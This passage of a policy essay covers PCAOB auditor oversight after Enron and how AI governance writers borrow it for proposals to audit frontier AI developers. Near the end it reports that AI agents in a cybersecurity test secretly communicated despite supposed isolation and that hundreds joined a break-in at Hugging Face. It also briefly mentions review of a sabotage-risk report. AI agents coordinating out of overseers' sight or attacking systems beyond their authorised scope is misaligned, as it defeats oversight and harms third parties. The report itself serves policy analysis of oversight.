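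The case shows that KPMG took inspections seriously enough to break the rules to improve its results, and that those results depend heavily on firms not knowing in advance what will be inspected. Hilary and Lennox had worried that firms would tidy their paperwork for peer reviewers. KPMG did much the same for the PCAOB's government-backed inspectors, with help from people who had recently worked at the PCAOB.

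Other critics think that inspection misses the root of the problem, which is that the audited company pays its auditor. The Act left this in place, though it moved the hiring decision from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), argued that most bias is unconscious, so auditors who want to keep a client will misjudge its accounts in good faith. Punishing dishonesty does little to prevent this. They proposed fixed-term contracts during which a client could not dismiss its auditor. The studies of inspections don't show whether this would work better, because clients paid the auditors on both sides of each comparison.

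### Political control of the PCAOB

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from politics by letting the SEC remove board members only for good cause. The president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. A small accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised joined a lawsuit against this arrangement, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the double protection violated the separation of powers. The Court struck down the protection for board members and left the PCAOB otherwise intact. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss members at will, and it removed the chair in 2021 after the White House changed parties.

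In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, so the Senate dropped it without voting on its merits. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4% below the previous year's, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move*). In August it announced plans to close the office that represented investors (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other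 offices*). It has asked the SEC to approve a 2027 budget of $350 million.

A former board member argues for changing the PCAOB in the Cato Institute article that calls self-regulation a failure. The article notes that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% in four years, and that about 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor breaches such as late forms. Those orders produced only 6% of the fines. The former member also thinks that inspectors punish poor documentation more than poor auditing, because they were finding more deficiencies while companies were correcting their accounts less often. But corrections would also be expected to fall if inspections were improving audits. The article proposes folding the PCAOB into the SEC or, failing that, having it examine firms' quality-control systems and fewer individual audits.

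The PCAOB is now moving in that second direction. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 includes an overhaul of inspections (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), and Logothetis wants them to focus on quality control. That focus would bring inspections closer to peer review, which also judged a firm mainly by its quality control system, though the examiners would still be independent of the firms. But inspectors who read fewer audits would be less likely to notice when a system that looked good on paper was producing bad audits.

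A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, is central to this plan. For more than two decades the PCAOB has relied on quality-control rules that it inherited from the AICPA and the SECPS, and some of them remain in force until 15 December 2026. The board adopted QC 1000 in 2024 to replace them, then delayed it by a year after firms complained about the cost. In September 2026 the PCAOB relaxed it:

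- The largest firms no longer need someone from outside the firm to check how they evaluate their own quality controls.
- Firms that register but do no relevant audits no longer have to design a full control system.
- A firm that finds a deficient audit must look for similar problems elsewhere only if the deficiency could have left its conclusion wrong or without enough evidence.
- Firms must keep the records for five years instead of seven.

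The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). The exemption for inactive firms is easy to defend because those firms perform no audits. Supporters of lighter rules point out that the number of registered firms fell by about 21% between 2021 and 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens*, 2026). That decline matters less if the firms that left were weak, as many of those that left after 2002 were. Dropping the outside check is harder to justify, because the firms subject to it were those that could best afford it. Investor groups had accepted the delay but warned the PCAOB not to use it as a pretext for broader revisions.

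### The latest inspection results

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Ho and Flook give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency in each of the last three years:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
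| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the Big Four's earlier rate of improvement would have brought them to between 14% and 17%, and that a drop as large as the actual one would occur by chance only once in 14,000 times. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing comparable this time.

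Kramer also noticed that the board dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, while this year's dates are spread over nine weeks and EY's is the last. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board or, less likely, the SEC to remove findings. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both came from EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of any decision about the firm.

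He admits this is speculation. His calculation rules out luck, but it can't show whether audits got better, inspectors got softer, or inspectors selected different audits. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which fits any of these explanations. The drafts and the firms' objections would help settle the question, but the Act keeps both confidential. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for them and that Congress hold hearings.

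## How writers on AI governance use the case

Most writers on AI governance who use the story of Enron and the PCAOB take a design lesson from it: AI companies need outside auditors they don't control, and somebody has to check those auditors' work. A few use the story, or the history around it, to predict that the companies' voluntary safety rules will give way to law after a serious failure. The lesson doesn't depend on the prediction, since a legislature could copy the PCAOB without waiting for a scandal.

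### Who makes the prediction

Hardly anyone states the prediction outright. The closest is an opinion article in Accounting Today, *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, which describes the quiet failure that would make an "AI Assurance Agency" unavoidable. A public record would show that professionals had come to rely on AI systems for important judgments, and that developers knew of flaws they had not properly disclosed. The article's main precedent is the creation of the SEC and federal deposit insurance after the crash of 1929, not Enron. Its author wants accountants to start work before the failure happens.

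Accounting Today's article *AI cannot audit itself and the profession knows why* urges accountants not to wait for another Enron, and claims that the profession "did not wait" when it faced Sarbanes-Oxley. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record, since the AICPA and the largest firms generally opposed strict outside oversight even after Enron collapsed.

A failure that few people notice also seems unlikely to prompt a law. Within a few weeks, Congress faced a restatement, a bankruptcy and shredded documents at Enron. Bad AI advice might cause harm one wrong decision at a time, without ever producing an event that legislators have to respond to.

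Other writers make similar points but not the prediction itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after a disaster. The United States, for example, made drug approval compulsory after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. They hope AI can break this pattern, as aviation partly did when its leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying would not be profitable without federal safety standards. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants Congress to act "before a crisis forces something worse", but he does not base this on Enron.

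Lists of disasters that led to laws are weak evidence that an AI disaster would lead to one, because they leave out the disasters that didn't. The auditing scandals of the 1970s, for example, led to peer review, and Congress didn't pass a statute for another 25 years.

### Who should pick, pay and oversee the auditors

The design lesson has more supporters and better evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares American audit systems in fields from nursing homes to organic food and collects research on what makes them work. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Other research found that car owners pick lenient inspectors when they have a choice.

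Raji and colleagues found the same conflict in early AI audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading it. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also cite Andersen's fees from Enron and the PCAOB's experience to support creating an oversight board for AI auditors. The board could discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

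Congress created an oversight board for auditors, the PCAOB, in 2002 but left clients paying their auditors. The PCAOB's record therefore supports an oversight board, but the case for a central fund to pay auditors rests on evidence from other fields. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sums up Enron in a maxim: "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker." That is too strong, because studies found that audits improved under PCAOB inspection even though clients were still paying for them.

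In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe Enron as a notorious case of failed outside scrutiny. They blame the auditors' lack of independence, their incentives not to criticise Enron, formulaic standards, and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. They set out six requirements for scrutinising AI, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise.

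They want developers to secure the examiners' independence by giving up some control over who examines them, who pays, what the examiners study and can see, and what happens to the findings. Peer review lacked this independence because firms chose their reviewers, and the reviewers could not examine disputed audits. By a searching attitude, which has no precedent in accounting, they mean that examiners should work like scientists looking for unknown dangers rather than like auditors comparing a system with best practice.

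### Proposals for a PCAOB for AI

NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, discussed the accounting model in *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of its report on how to hold AI companies to account. It judged the financial system "relatively effective" and passed on ideas from public comments. One was to form boards like the PCAOB to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another was to require public companies that work on AI to assess their own risk controls every year and have auditors attest to the result. PwC, a Big Four accounting firm that could expect to sell AI audits, told NTIA to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard".

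Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan, in which private auditors with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Today's audits reach about this level at best. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. That would address a weakness of the accounting model, since audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

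Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. They suggest it might test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which goes further than a PCAOB inspection. They also warn that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors treating audits as checklists and missing larger problems.

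A preprint, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), borrows the Act's main provisions: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It adds two rules with no equivalent in accounting. Companies would have to disclose features that make their systems seem human, and could not escape blame by treating an AI system as a legal person. The preprint argues that AI today resembles accounting before the Act, partly because nobody requires outside verification. But public companies had needed outside audits since the 1930s, and in 2001 they lacked a strong check on the auditors. On outside verification, most AI developers are closer to American companies before 1933.

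Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, worry more about standards going out of date. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to handle images within about a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have been useless. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards with help from developers, regulators and the public, and they doubt the credibility of standards that the industry writes for itself. They also want auditors to report a safety failure even if the developer has already fixed it. The PCAOB, by contrast, withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm has since fixed the problems, so other firms learn nothing from the mistake.

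Stein, Gandhi and colleagues write in *Public vs Private Bodies* that accounting may be the wrong model for the most dangerous tests of AI. They compared nine audit systems and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the possible harm is severe and the information sensitive, as in nuclear security and aviation. Company accounts ranked low on these measures, which helps explain why private firms audit them. Stein and colleagues would leave audits of an AI company's governance and most of its security to private firms under public oversight. But they want public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, to run tests that involve a model's inner workings and critical risks such as threats to national security. Running these tests could take hundreds of staff in a country the size of the United States.

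Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. The comparison of nine systems can't settle whether private auditors are better, because it shows how governments have arranged audits, not which arrangements work best.

Enron also serves as a warning about company culture. Tech Policy Press' *What today's AI companies can learn from the fall of Enron* recalls that Enron's ethical principles were empty words and that employees who questioned its accounts were ignored or faced retaliation. This advice is about how AI companies should run themselves and has little bearing on who should audit them.

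### The case for supervised self-regulation

Thomas draws nearly the opposite conclusion from finance. In an earlier essay, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Brokers must join it and fund it through fees, and the SEC approves its rules. FINRA succeeded the NASD, the model for Representative Moss's 1978 bill for accountants, so Thomas is proposing for AI roughly what Congress declined to try for auditors.

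He argues that a company that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers, so each company cuts back on testing even if all of them would prefer not to. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped a safety commitment in 2026. He thinks a body that every developer had to join could hold them all to the same rules, and a law could protect it from antitrust suits. The body could also draw on the companies' own experts and change its rules faster than Congress can.

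Google adopted the idea in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a version in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another version, which the White House was reviewing.

Thomas's later essay has answers to most of what sank the POB:

| Weakness of peer review and the POB | Thomas's remedy | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
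| Audit firms could withhold the POB's money | A levy on suppliers of computing power, within limits set by law | Some suppliers, such as Google, are also developers |
| Firms chose their own reviewers | The body's own staff examine developers | Developers lend staff to the committees that draft the rules |
| The POB could not overrule the accountants' committees | Independent governors outnumber industry governors on the board | Most industry governors must approve each new independent governor |
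| An expelled firm could go on auditing | Every frontier developer must obey the rules, and the supervising agency can suspend a model | Rules for foreign models are hard to enforce |
| The SEC did not think it could require peer review | The agency can write a rule if the body fails to, and can punish developers itself | The agency answers to the president |

The approval rule is the weakest part of Thomas's proposal. He wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would let developers keep out their toughest critics. He also expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised. Hilary and Lennox's finding that competitors were harsher reviewers gives this some support. But Thomas expects only about a dozen members, and the Big Five kept giving one another passing reviews in a similarly small group.

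His FINRA for AI would have one advantage over the PCAOB, which is better protection from the president. Only the board could remove its own members, whereas the SEC can dismiss PCAOB members at will. But it would be less protected from the industry than the PCAOB is.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body of this kind could work but distrust its funding. They compare the body to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would use industry money for shared testing tools, not for writing safety standards, and would have institutions with a record of public-interest work do the evaluations.

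### How far AI resembles auditing

All of these plans need criteria to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules for company accounts and separate standards for auditing them. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough, and Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Accounting Today answers that auditors test a bank's controls over transactions rather than checking every transaction, and could do the same for AI. Testing controls can show, for example, whether a company followed its own testing procedure, but not whether the procedure would detect a dangerous model. Companies' own claims are also often too vague to verify.

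The harm from a failed AI audit is also harder to measure. Enron's restatement gave a dollar figure for the errors in the accounts Andersen had approved, but there is no equivalent correct record against which to compare an AI model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. Without a comparable measure, it would also be difficult to judge an AI oversight board, since much of the research on PCAOB inspections relies on corrected accounts and other published figures.

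AI examiners are also scarce. The PCAOB could recruit experienced inspectors because the United States had a large accounting profession. Brundage and colleagues describe a handful of private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government institutes. These evaluators usually get a few weeks or less with a model, and have far less computing power than the developer. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. Accountants can learn to check a factory's inventory without having run a factory, but many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at the companies they would be auditing.

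AI has something like peer review. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, which Brundage and colleagues count as a promising development. The AICPA's ban on reciprocal reviews would have prohibited this exchange. It was also voluntary, and had no equivalent of the POB or of the committee that had to accept each peer review. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was closer to an outside audit. METR read the unredacted version and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

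### Laws that came without an Enron

American states began passing laws on frontier AI before any collapse like Enron's. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The California law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for such reports. Neither law requires annual independent audits, which Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first of its kind in any state.

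The nearest thing to an AI scandal came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. California and New York had passed their laws months earlier. The governor of Illinois signed its law that July, but the legislature had probably passed the bill before the break-in, since its main session normally finishes at the end of May.

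These dates are evidence against a strict version of the prediction, in which law comes only after a failure. A weaker version, in which only something as strict as the PCAOB requires a disaster, could still be true, because the California and New York laws rely mostly on disclosure and are much milder than Sarbanes-Oxley.

The AI industry's attitude also differs from that of the accounting firms, which resisted strict oversight until the end. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The federal government has also already intervened without a new statute. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

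The proposal in Congress closest to the accounting model also predates the break-in. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, would license private auditors. They would check developers' safety frameworks and how well developers followed them, and could refer violations to the attorney general. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would be audited every six months.

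The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The suspension would be a serious drawback if the federal auditors took years to become effective, which is likely while there are so few of them.

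On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to the June draft. It keeps the independent audits and adds requirements that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September it was competing for attention with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

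In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. It is too early to rule out a federal law, since Congress took almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass Sarbanes-Oxley.
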